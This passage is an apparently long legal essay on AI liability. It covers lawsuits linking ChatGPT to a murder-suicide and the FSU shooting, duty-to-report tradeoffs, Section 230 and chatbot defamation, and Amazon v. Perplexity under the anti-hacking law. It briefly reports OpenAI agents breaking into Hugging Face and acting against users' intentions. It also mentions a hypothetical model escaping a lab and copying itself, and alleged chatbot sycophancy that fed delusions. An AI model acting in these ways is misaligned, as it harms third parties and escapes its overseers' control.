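A federal judge may also decide whether ChatGPT was defective. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over the killing that led to First County Bank's case. He doubted that the state case would settle every issue, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His ruling was about the overlap between the lawsuits and did not address the question of defect.

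### When the victim never used the chatbot

Suzanne Adams, the woman in that case, was 83 when her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Adams never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use, so the company cannot argue that she broke them. Strict product liability has long protected bystanders, and anyone who sues over a large-scale disaster caused by AI will probably be a bystander too.

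The suits over the shooting at Florida State University are harder for plaintiffs. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people there and wounded six. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, on where and when he would find the most potential victims and which gun and ammunition to use. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. The company replied that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" that anyone could find in public sources (Fortune, 2026). A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

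OpenAI told the court in September that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits and added that ChatGPT is not a product. Joshi has argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

The argument about public facts has some force. Hunters and novelists ask about ammunition, and a chatbot that refused them all would be much less useful. But if ChatGPT told a man when he would find the most victims on a campus, it gave him more than the facts in a reference book. If the suits survive OpenAI's motion to dismiss, the chat logs should show whether it did.

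American law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, except on people in certain relationships and those who helped create the danger. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist who should realise that a patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Many people confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist, but OpenAI has not examined them and may not know their names. A Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, so Joshi would do better to argue that OpenAI increased the danger by answering.

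OpenAI has a weaker claim to ignorance about the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Plaintiffs in seven suits described by Michigan Public (2026) allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities. Altman apologised to the town in April. The Canadian plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have acted on what it knew, whereas a ruling for the Florida plaintiffs on the duty to warn could require it to look for signs of danger it had not already flagged.

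### What a duty to report would require

To meet a duty to look for dangerous users, a company would have to run a classifier over every conversation, send the most alarming ones to human reviewers, identify the user and decide whom to call. Because attackers are rare, even a very good classifier would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 800 of a chatbot's 800 million users are planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 720 attackers and about 800,000 innocent people. Reviewers would have to read more than 1,100 innocent users' conversations for each attacker they found.

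OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers already examine conversations in which users plan to harm others and may tell the police about an imminent threat. It did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing privacy. A legal duty to report threats would therefore reduce privacy mainly through more human reading and more calls to the police. A company that must pay damages when it misses an attacker, but not when it reports an innocent user, will report too many people. A police visit can be frightening or even dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis, and people who fear one may stop confiding in anybody.

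A duty that applied only to what a company already knew would protect privacy better, but it would give the company a reason to monitor less. Courts could reduce both problems by requiring a report only when a human reviewer has found a specific and credible threat, and by separately requiring reasonable monitoring. Neither duty would work for open-weight models, because their developers usually cannot see the conversations.

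Courts can also act against a user whom a complainant can name, without requiring surveillance of other users. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco judge that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked until a further hearing.

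### What OpenAI changed after the suits

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about users in distress, in which the company admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promised to improve them. A week later it announced parental controls, which it launched in September 2025. It also began sending sensitive conversations to models that take longer to reason, and later introduced software that estimates users' ages. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By May 2026 it had added Trusted Contact alerts for cases of serious distress, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI sued over alleged ChatGPT role in Florida State University shooting*.

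The timing suggests that litigation mattered, and OpenAI's post referred to "recent heartbreaking cases". But the company had other reasons to act. It had withdrawn an excessively sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, months before the Raines sued. The Federal Trade Commission began asking OpenAI and other companies about children and companion chatbots that September, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said very few people still chose the model. The suits most likely hastened the parental controls and had less to do with the retirement. Internal emails obtained in discovery could clarify the suits' influence if they become public.

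The families may be able to use these improvements as evidence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in strict-liability cases may tell jurors about safety changes a company made after an injury. The court reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous and risk more lawsuits just to keep such evidence from a jury. Federal courts generally don't allow this evidence to prove a defect, but they may admit it if the company denies that a safer design was feasible.

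### Whether rules about one death carry over to catastrophes

Some of what the families want would also reduce larger dangers. If a jury punished OpenAI for releasing GPT-4o after a week of tests, developers would have a reason to spend more time on all their safety tests, including those for biological weapons. A duty to act on flagged accounts could prevent a mass poisoning as well as a shooting.

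Other rules would transfer poorly to catastrophic risks. Crisis lines and parental controls are meant to keep users from harming themselves, so they would do little to stop a terrorist who wants a pathogen. Ordinary consumers have no settled expectations about an AI system that copies itself to other computers. Strict product liability normally applies only to products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed. If a model escaped from a laboratory before its release, the victims would need another legal theory.

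In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the resulting harm even if they had been careful. Under negligence law, a victim has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and for some AI risks nobody yet knows of one. Strict liability would make developers consider whether to build or release a system at all. It would also leave the choice of precautions to the developer, which usually knows more about its model than a regulator does.

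Damages cannot deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company owns. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, which no AI developer could pay. A company that would go bankrupt either way has no financial reason to prefer a $1 trillion accident to a $16 trillion one.

Weil therefore wanted courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, an expected cost of $100 million, and the same fault has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident first. If the company had to pay an extra $1 billion after the smaller accident, its expected payment would also be $100 million, so it would have the right incentive before anything happened. Weil also proposed compulsory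 insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to inspect the model, but a legislature would have to require it.

Weil's theory is the best available answer to insolvency, but it depends on small accidents that resemble the large ones. A teenager's suicide reveals little about the chance of an engineered pandemic, so under it the Raines' case would justify little or no additional penalty for that danger. The Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages. It has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that juries may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. A penalty for harm that never happened would be even harder to defend.

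Causation is also hard to prove. Joshi says ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in the Florida shooting, according to CyberScoop, and the records of one man's conversations may prove it. After an attack with a biological weapon, investigators might find that the attacker had used several models, one of them open-weight, along with textbooks and a laboratory course. Each developer could say that the attacker would have succeeded without its model. Courts have divided liability among manufacturers when nobody could tell whose product did the damage, but only rarely, and many would treat the attacker's crime as breaking the chain of causation.

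A private plaintiff must also normally wait for an injury before suing. Weil's scheme tries to influence companies earlier through the prospect of liability, which works only if executives take remote risks seriously. State attorneys general don't have to wait for a disaster, because consumer-protection laws let them sue over misleading statements about safety. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida, and part of their case concerns AI agents that act against their users' intentions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they cited OpenAI's admissions about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. But most of these claims depend on what OpenAI told the public, so a developer could avoid many of them by promising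 less.

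## Section 230: whether a law about users' posts protects AI output

One of OpenAI's defences against the Raines is Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content provided by others. If it covers ChatGPT's replies, a judge could dismiss many of the families' claims without considering whether the chatbot's design was defective, and before their lawyers saw any of OpenAI's safety tests. The law would also override many state laws that hold developers liable for what their models write. But ChatGPT composes its own replies, and Congress had in mind services that carried other people's messages.

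### How two libel rulings led to the statute

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a gossip newsletter it made available to subscribers without reviewing it. The judge compared the company to a bookshop, which is liable for a libellous book only if it knew or should have known what the book said.

Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York state judge ruled against a more careful company. An anonymous user of Prodigy's bulletin boards had accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and removed offensive posts. The judge decided that this made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, which can be liable for libel even if nobody has complained.

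Together the rulings meant that a service was legally safer if it never looked at its users' posts. Congress responded with Section 230. Its main clause forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another clause protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. The victim of a libel can still sue whoever wrote it.

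Congress did not say what happens after someone complains about a post. In April 1995 someone used AOL to advertise T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to remove the advertisements. He later argued in court that the statute only stopped judges from treating AOL as a publisher, so AOL still had the same duty as a bookshop to act once it knew about the advertisements.

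In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protects distributors too. The court feared that if services had a duty to act on complaints, they would delete whatever anyone objected to. Other appeals courts followed this broad reading for decades, making *Zeran* a useful example of how long an early ruling can last.

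### Who created the content

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, applied its three-part test this year in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a suit over Facebook's role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. A defendant is protected if:

- it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
- the plaintiff's claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker;
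- the information came from another "information content provider".

A chatbot website almost certainly satisfies the first part, and a libel claim satisfies the second. The dispute over generative AI concerns the third. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, a definition that Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) applies to AI-generated advertising. A company can therefore lose its protection for content it created jointly with a user. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a flat-sharing site was partly responsible for discriminatory profiles because it had required users to state their sex and sexual orientation. The site kept its protection for what users wrote in an open comment box.

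In the drain case, a search engine that linked to a forum post recommending the dangerous mixture would be protected. There would be a reasonable argument for also protecting a chatbot that copied the post word for word and named the forum. Protection would be harder to justify if the chatbot composed the instructions itself, because it is hard to see who else provided them.

Developers could reply that a chatbot only "remixes" information from its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers that this argument should fail when the false statement did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. Developers could also reply that the user's prompt produced the text. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators, according to Reason. That would not help most developers, since the statute denies protection to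 anyone responsible "in part" for the content, but it might help one whose chatbot merely translated a libel that the user had typed in.

Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who wrote the statute with Ron Wyden, agrees that it does not protect a company whose chatbot is the speaker. A former legislator's opinion does not bind a court, but the statute's history supports him. Congress wanted to stop companies from being punished for moderating other people's posts. A developer that is responsible for its chatbot's words has no such reason to avoid moderation, because blocking a harmful answer also prevents a lawsuit over it.

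Section 230 probably still protects companies that host AI material made by others. Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reports that a federal judge struck down a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes, in a case brought by Elon Musk's company X and others. The judge ruled against the law because it made platforms responsible for their users' videos. By the same reasoning, a website might claim protection when a user uploads a dangerous open-weight model. No court seems to have considered that argument, but it would matter a good deal to anyone trying to stop such a model from spreading.

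### What courts have held so far

The Supreme Court had a chance to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, argued that YouTube had recommended ISIS videos. During oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI can generate poetry and polemics, that this goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's content, and that such output is not protected. He then asked the lawyer to assume this was right. People often quote the remark, but it is not even dictum because it is not part of a judicial opinion. The Court sent the case back without interpreting Section 230, because its ruling for Twitter in *Taamneh* the same day meant that the family's claims would probably fail regardless.

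In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit narrowed Section 230's protection for recommendations. TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, a video of a "Blackout Challenge" in which people choke themselves, and she died attempting it. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, where the Supreme Court treated a platform's arrangement of posts as the platform's own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the arrangement is TikTok's own speech, it is not information provided by someone else. A court that accepts this would have even less reason to protect sentences a model composed. *Anderson* would bind the judge in the drain case, but the Second Circuit reached the opposite result on Facebook's recommendations in 2019.

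The clearest ruling on generated content is *Bouck v. Meta*. Scammers had used Facebook and Instagram ads, some featuring the television investor Kevin O'Leary, to push up the price of a Chinese penny stock before selling their own shares. Investors alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that writes and illustrates ads. An advertiser who told the tool to promise huge weekly returns would receive several versions with new wording and pictures. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the scammers had inspired the words, but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

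On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent advertisements. He held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had chosen what the advertisements said. Together, the two rulings suggest that Section 230 protects AI that distributes content but not AI that writes it. Another ruling in the same district, *Ryan v. X* (2024), extended the protection to AI that moderates posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026).

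Baran, Kim and Halberstadter object that a generative tool is neutral, because its output depends on what the user asks for and it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. Their argument is strongest when the user supplies the lie and the tool only changes the font. But earlier courts called tools neutral when the tools passed on content that someone else had finished. A tool that generates a false promise that the user didn't supply has helped create it, even if it would have done the same for anyone.

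Seeborg also considered whether Meta knew about the fraud. He thought a glance at the advertisement should have aroused suspicion, and Meta replied that software, not a person, had reviewed it. Seeborg called the reply "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, complains that the judge treated the hard question of when a machine "knows" something superficially. The criticism is fair, but if only human review counted as knowledge, a company could avoid responsibility by removing its human reviewers. As companies give more of their safety monitoring to AI, judges will have to decide whether a warning that only software has processed counts as the company's knowledge.

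*Bouck* is weak authority. Seeborg was ruling on unproven allegations, and he dismissed the case in June. He reasoned that if Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares, the claim was really one for securities fraud, and a 1998 federal law bars class actions of that kind under state law. The argument that defeated Section 230 therefore led to the dismissal. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, nevertheless thought the March ruling should worry many company boards. Seeborg is also hearing the federal suit against OpenAI over the killing of Suzanne Adams, so he may have to decide whether his reasoning applies to ChatGPT.

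A ruling may also come from the lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee alleged that Grok had turned photographs of them into sexual images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies the case as a possible test of Section 230. In such a case, the user provides the photograph and the request, but the model creates the part that makes the image unlawful. The first dispute may be over venue, since xAI has asked to move a proposed class action over Grok's images from San José to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

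### Why AI companies seldom raise the defence

Character Technologies did not invoke Section 230 against Megan Garcia, according to AI Standard of Care. OpenAI did invoke it against the Raines, but no court appears to have ruled on that defense yet. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring said courts had still not settled how Section 230 applies to generative features.

Companies do not usually explain why they leave out a defence, but they likely have several reasons for not raising Section 230. The defence may well fail, and a published ruling against it would help later plaintiffs. It also fits badly with developers' other arguments. A company that claims free-speech protection for a chatbot's text as its own expression cannot easily also claim that the text came from someone else. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI argues that training creates something new, so it would be awkward to tell another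 judge that ChatGPT only passes on other people's information.

A prominent win could also provoke Congress. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from the statute, and that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Finally, developers often have safer defences under ordinary law, as OpenAI showed in Georgia.

### Responsibility for false statements

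Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, complaining that ChatGPT had told a journalist he was accused of embezzling from a non-profit group. No such accusation existed. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial and without relying on Section 230. It held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the text as fact, and that the journalist had not believed it. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court also treated OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce such errors as evidence that the company had not been careless.

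The ruling rewards developers for making their models more accurate, but also for adding a warning, which is much cheaper. A warning can show that nobody should have believed a libel. It does much less to protect a teenager in crisis or the victims of someone who followed a chatbot's accurate instructions.

Google relied on *Walters* when Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it in Delaware over 22 false statements by its AI tools, including that he had committed sexual assault and had taken part in the January 6 riot. In July, the judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google's three arguments concerned damages, whether anyone else had received the statements, and its state of mind, and none mentioned Section 230. Google also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

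Starbuck had written to Google's lawyers twice before the statements he sued over. Judge Adams held that the letters could help show that Google knew its AI was producing falsehoods and did nothing. Zeran had also complained to AOL, but the Fourth Circuit read Section 230 in a way that made his complaints legally irrelevant. Without Section 230, a complaint about a chatbot can become evidence against its developer. This gives the developer a reason to investigate reports of errors, but it also gives people an incentive to complain about true statements they dislike.

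Adams's treatment of the AI's statements about itself was less convincing. Google's AI had allegedly told Starbuck that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that its engineers had designed it to harm people like him. Google objected that Starbuck could not call the AI a habitual liar and then believe its confession. Adams let the statements count for now because, at this stage, Delaware law requires only that a claim be conceivable. But a language model usually has no reliable information about its makers' motives, and a persistent user can often get one to confess to almost anything. If later judges give such confessions much weight, plaintiffs will be able to manufacture evidence.

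A German court has gone further than any American one. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. In 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction forbidding Google to repeat the claims. It found that the summaries contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources, and called them "the defendant's own statements", according to Techdirt's *Liability stories*. The court was applying German law, but the issue was much the same as in the third part of the Section 230 test.

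The Munich judges also rejected Google's argument that users could check the results for themselves, whereas the Georgia court had given great weight to ChatGPT's warnings. No developer can guarantee that its model will never make a mistake, so if warnings are no defence, a company must either pay for some errors or withdraw the feature. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the ruling could make many uses of AI agents unprofitable, and he is content with that outcome if companies will not take responsibility for their agents' output. Google has said it will appeal, so the injunction may not last.

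### How social-media rulings reach AI

Families suing social-media companies have tried to avoid Section 230 by challenging a product's design instead of its users' posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive too fast. Snap could have removed the filter without checking anyone's messages. Such cases matter for AI because chatbot apps also have age checks, notifications and features that prolong use.

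In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman with addictive features, and awarded $6 million. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reported that Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. The judge refused in June, according to Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). In a separate case in March, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties in the state's consumer-protection suit against Meta over child safety. In April the highest court in Massachusetts let a similar state suit against Meta continue, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026).

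Jury verdicts set no precedent, but they show state officials and plaintiffs' lawyers which claims can win. Bernard and Hendrix found that many of the claims in the suits eight states brought against OpenAI in October echo those that Meta had settled with states in August. OpenAI has a weaker Section 230 defence than Meta because ChatGPT writes its own replies, while Meta can at least say that its users wrote the posts that kept a teenager scrolling.

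### When a company can appeal

Thousands of families, school districts and states sued Meta and other social-media companies in federal court in California. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims but not others, and Meta immediately appealed. On August 10, 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for three Ninth Circuit judges that the court had no power to hear the appeal yet.

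A party usually cannot appeal before a final judgment. A narrow exception covers orders that conclusively settle an important question, separate from the merits, that a court could not effectively review later. An official with immunity from suit can use this exception because going through a trial would destroy the right to avoid one. In Nguyen, the court held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, which an appeals court can still enforce after a trial.

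Section 230 provides that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state laws. Meta argued that the first half of this phrase would be pointless unless it prevented the suit itself. Nguyen answered that "cause of action" might cover requests for injunctions and "liability" might cover orders by state agencies, or that Congress might have repeated itself to be safe. She noted that other statutes explicitly grant immunity from suit. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have decided the point, reached the same result in 2016.

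Sophia Cope of the EFF called the result absurd. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), she argued that Meta can afford years of litigation but a small forum cannot, so small services will delete lawful posts to avoid being sued. She pointed out that in *Roommates.com* a larger panel of the same court had said the statute must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) quoted the court's warning in the same case about "death by ten thousand duck-bites" and argued that early dismissal is what makes the statute useful.

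EPIC, a privacy group, explains that the states had argued Meta's appeal was premature. The court agreed and gave the usual reason for limiting a case to a single appeal, that companies could otherwise delay it and make it more expensive by appealing each ruling separately. Nguyen added that the descriptions of Section 230 as immunity from suit in earlier cases were not binding, because none of those cases had decided when a company could appeal.

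The critics are right about the cost to a small service when a trial judge wrongly rejects the defence. But judges can still dismiss a case at the start, and a defendant who loses at that stage can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early. Meta had asked once in this litigation and the judge had refused, as Judge Conway refused Character Technologies.

The opinion lists outside briefs from two groups, neither of them for Meta. One group consisted of ten states and the District of Columbia, led by Vermont and New Hampshire. The other included EPIC, Common Sense Media, Cybersecurity for Democracy, legal scholars and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had also represented Garcia. Several of these organizations work on AI, but the opinion does not mention AI systems, and nobody had much reason to raise them in a dispute about the timing of appeals.

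The ruling nevertheless binds the federal trial courts in San Francisco and San José, where plaintiffs have sued many AI developers. A developer that loses a Section 230 motion there will usually have to go through discovery before it can appeal, so the plaintiffs' lawyers may see its safety tests and internal messages even if the defence eventually succeeds. The developer will also have a stronger reason to settle, which could leave it unclear for years whether the statute covers AI output. The ruling does not govern appeals in California's state courts, where the Raines and 32 other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI.

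## Amazon v. Perplexity: who is acting when an AI agent acts

In the Section 230 cases, judges ask who wrote a chatbot's words. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel, raise a similar question about actions. When an agent enters a website whose owner has forbidden agents, courts must decide whether the user or the company that made the agent has entered it. On August 4, 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on this question under the main anti-hacking law, and it decided that the user had. That answer works for an agent that buys paper towels, but much less well for one that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents had done the month before.

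### What the anti-hacking law forbids

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal statute. Congress had passed its precursor two years earlier, after a series of computer break-ins and the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), a House committee called the film realistic. The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or beyond one's authorised access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. The victim can also sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

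The CFAA does not define "access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described it as "the act of entering a computer system itself" or a part of one, such as a folder or database. The Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money did not violate the CFAA, because he had permission to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. The Ninth Circuit was similarly cautious in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), ruling for a company that collected data from public web pages.

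But an older Ninth Circuit decision favoured Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook users had let an outside company act through their accounts, and Facebook told the company to stop. The court held the company liable for continuing, because the users' consent did not override Facebook's refusal. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the judges focused on authorisation and assumed the company had accessed Facebook's servers.

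### How the assistant shops

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes Comet, a browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon tells the Assistant to buy a 12-pack of paper towels.

1. The browser, which runs on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant, also on the user's computer, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's instruction.
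3. An AI model on those servers decides what to do next, such as clicking on a search result, and sends back a direction.
4. The browser carries out the click, Amazon sends a new page, and the cycle repeats until the order is complete.

Amazon's servers therefore exchange data only with the user's computer, although Perplexity's model chooses what to click. The user's password and cookie, a string of characters that Amazon uses to recognise a logged-in customer, also stay on that computer.

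Browsers normally send each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Comet sent the same string as Google's Chrome, and Perplexity declined to signal when its agent was active, which would have let Amazon block the agent. Amazon called this a disguise. The security engineer Eric Rescorla replies, in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, that browsers have long imitated one another because websites treat unfamiliar ones badly. Even Chrome's string includes the names Mozilla and Safari. This is a good reason for Comet not to identify itself but a weaker one for concealing an agent, since a website's operator may need to know when software is making the choices, regardless of the browser.

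### From the complaint to the refusal to rehear

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents could not use the store. It later tried to block the Assistant and sent a cease-and-desist letter. In November 2025 it sued in federal court in San Francisco under the CFAA and a similar California statute. Amazon said criminals could hijack Comet to steal customers' data, and that the Assistant spoiled the shopping experience Amazon had designed.

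On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She considered the question close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) says her ruling extended *Power Ventures* to AI agents, so a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. Ballard Spahr reported that stays during the appeal kept the injunction from ever taking effect.

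At the argument in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Amazon's lawyer argued that the user could not be the only one accessing the store, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity.

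The panel lifted the injunction in August, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to Chesney.

### Why the court chose the user

The panel first found that the user's browser, not Perplexity itself, communicated with Amazon's servers. It then considered whether Perplexity accessed the servers through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, a term that includes companies but not software. However advanced the Assistant currently is, Smith wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The panel therefore concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent directions to the Assistant, but those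 acts did not by themselves mean it had accessed Amazon's computers.

The sentence about tools rules out the Assistant as the one acting, but it doesn't settle whether the user or Perplexity was, because both count as persons under the statute and either could use a tool. The court chose between them mainly by looking at which computer contacted Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court distinguished *Power Ventures* on that ground, because the defendant's own systems in that case had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

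Smith's second reason is stronger. The same words define the crime and the civil claim, and under the rule of lenity, courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was trespassing, a customer who had invited it in could be guilty of helping it. Congress probably did not intend a law against hackers to cover people who delegate their shopping.

The California statute defines access more broadly, to include "causing input to" a computer. The court held that the claim still failed because the user was the one accessing Amazon or causing the access. This reasoning is less convincing, because a company that decides where a browser should click is arguably causing the input.

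Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. The panel thought a worse shopping experience was an abstract injury and found little proof of the security risk, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Smith also thought that blocking the Assistant would leave shoppers with fewer options and hold back a new technology without good reason.

The opinion is deliberately narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists what the panel did not decide: whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the website. The panel also left open whether Perplexity had changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon began blocking it.

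A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. After the Ninth Circuit ruled against LinkedIn, a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. But IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's terms on agents address customers who deploy them, not companies like Perplexity. Amazon may therefore have to enforce those terms against its own customers. Bristows' *Agentic AI* warns that if an agent does something its user never wanted, the user may have little recourse against the supplier under their contract.

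### The outside briefs and the case for the ruling

Outsiders filed seven briefs before the decision, and two supported Perplexity. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Northern California affiliate and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University wrote one on behalf of journalism and research. EFF, which defends programmers and security researchers against computer-crime claims, wrote the other. Four organizations joined EFF's brief: Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes AI models for research; the Alliance for Responsible Data Collection, which wants public web data to stay accessible; and Digital Medusa, a firm that advises on internet governance.

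News publishers supported Amazon. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 of them, argued that its members need to keep unauthorised bots outside their paywalls and show advertisers that their readers are human. Digital Content Next, whose members include the New York Times and NPR, has a similar interest in subscriptions and advertising, according to PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing*.

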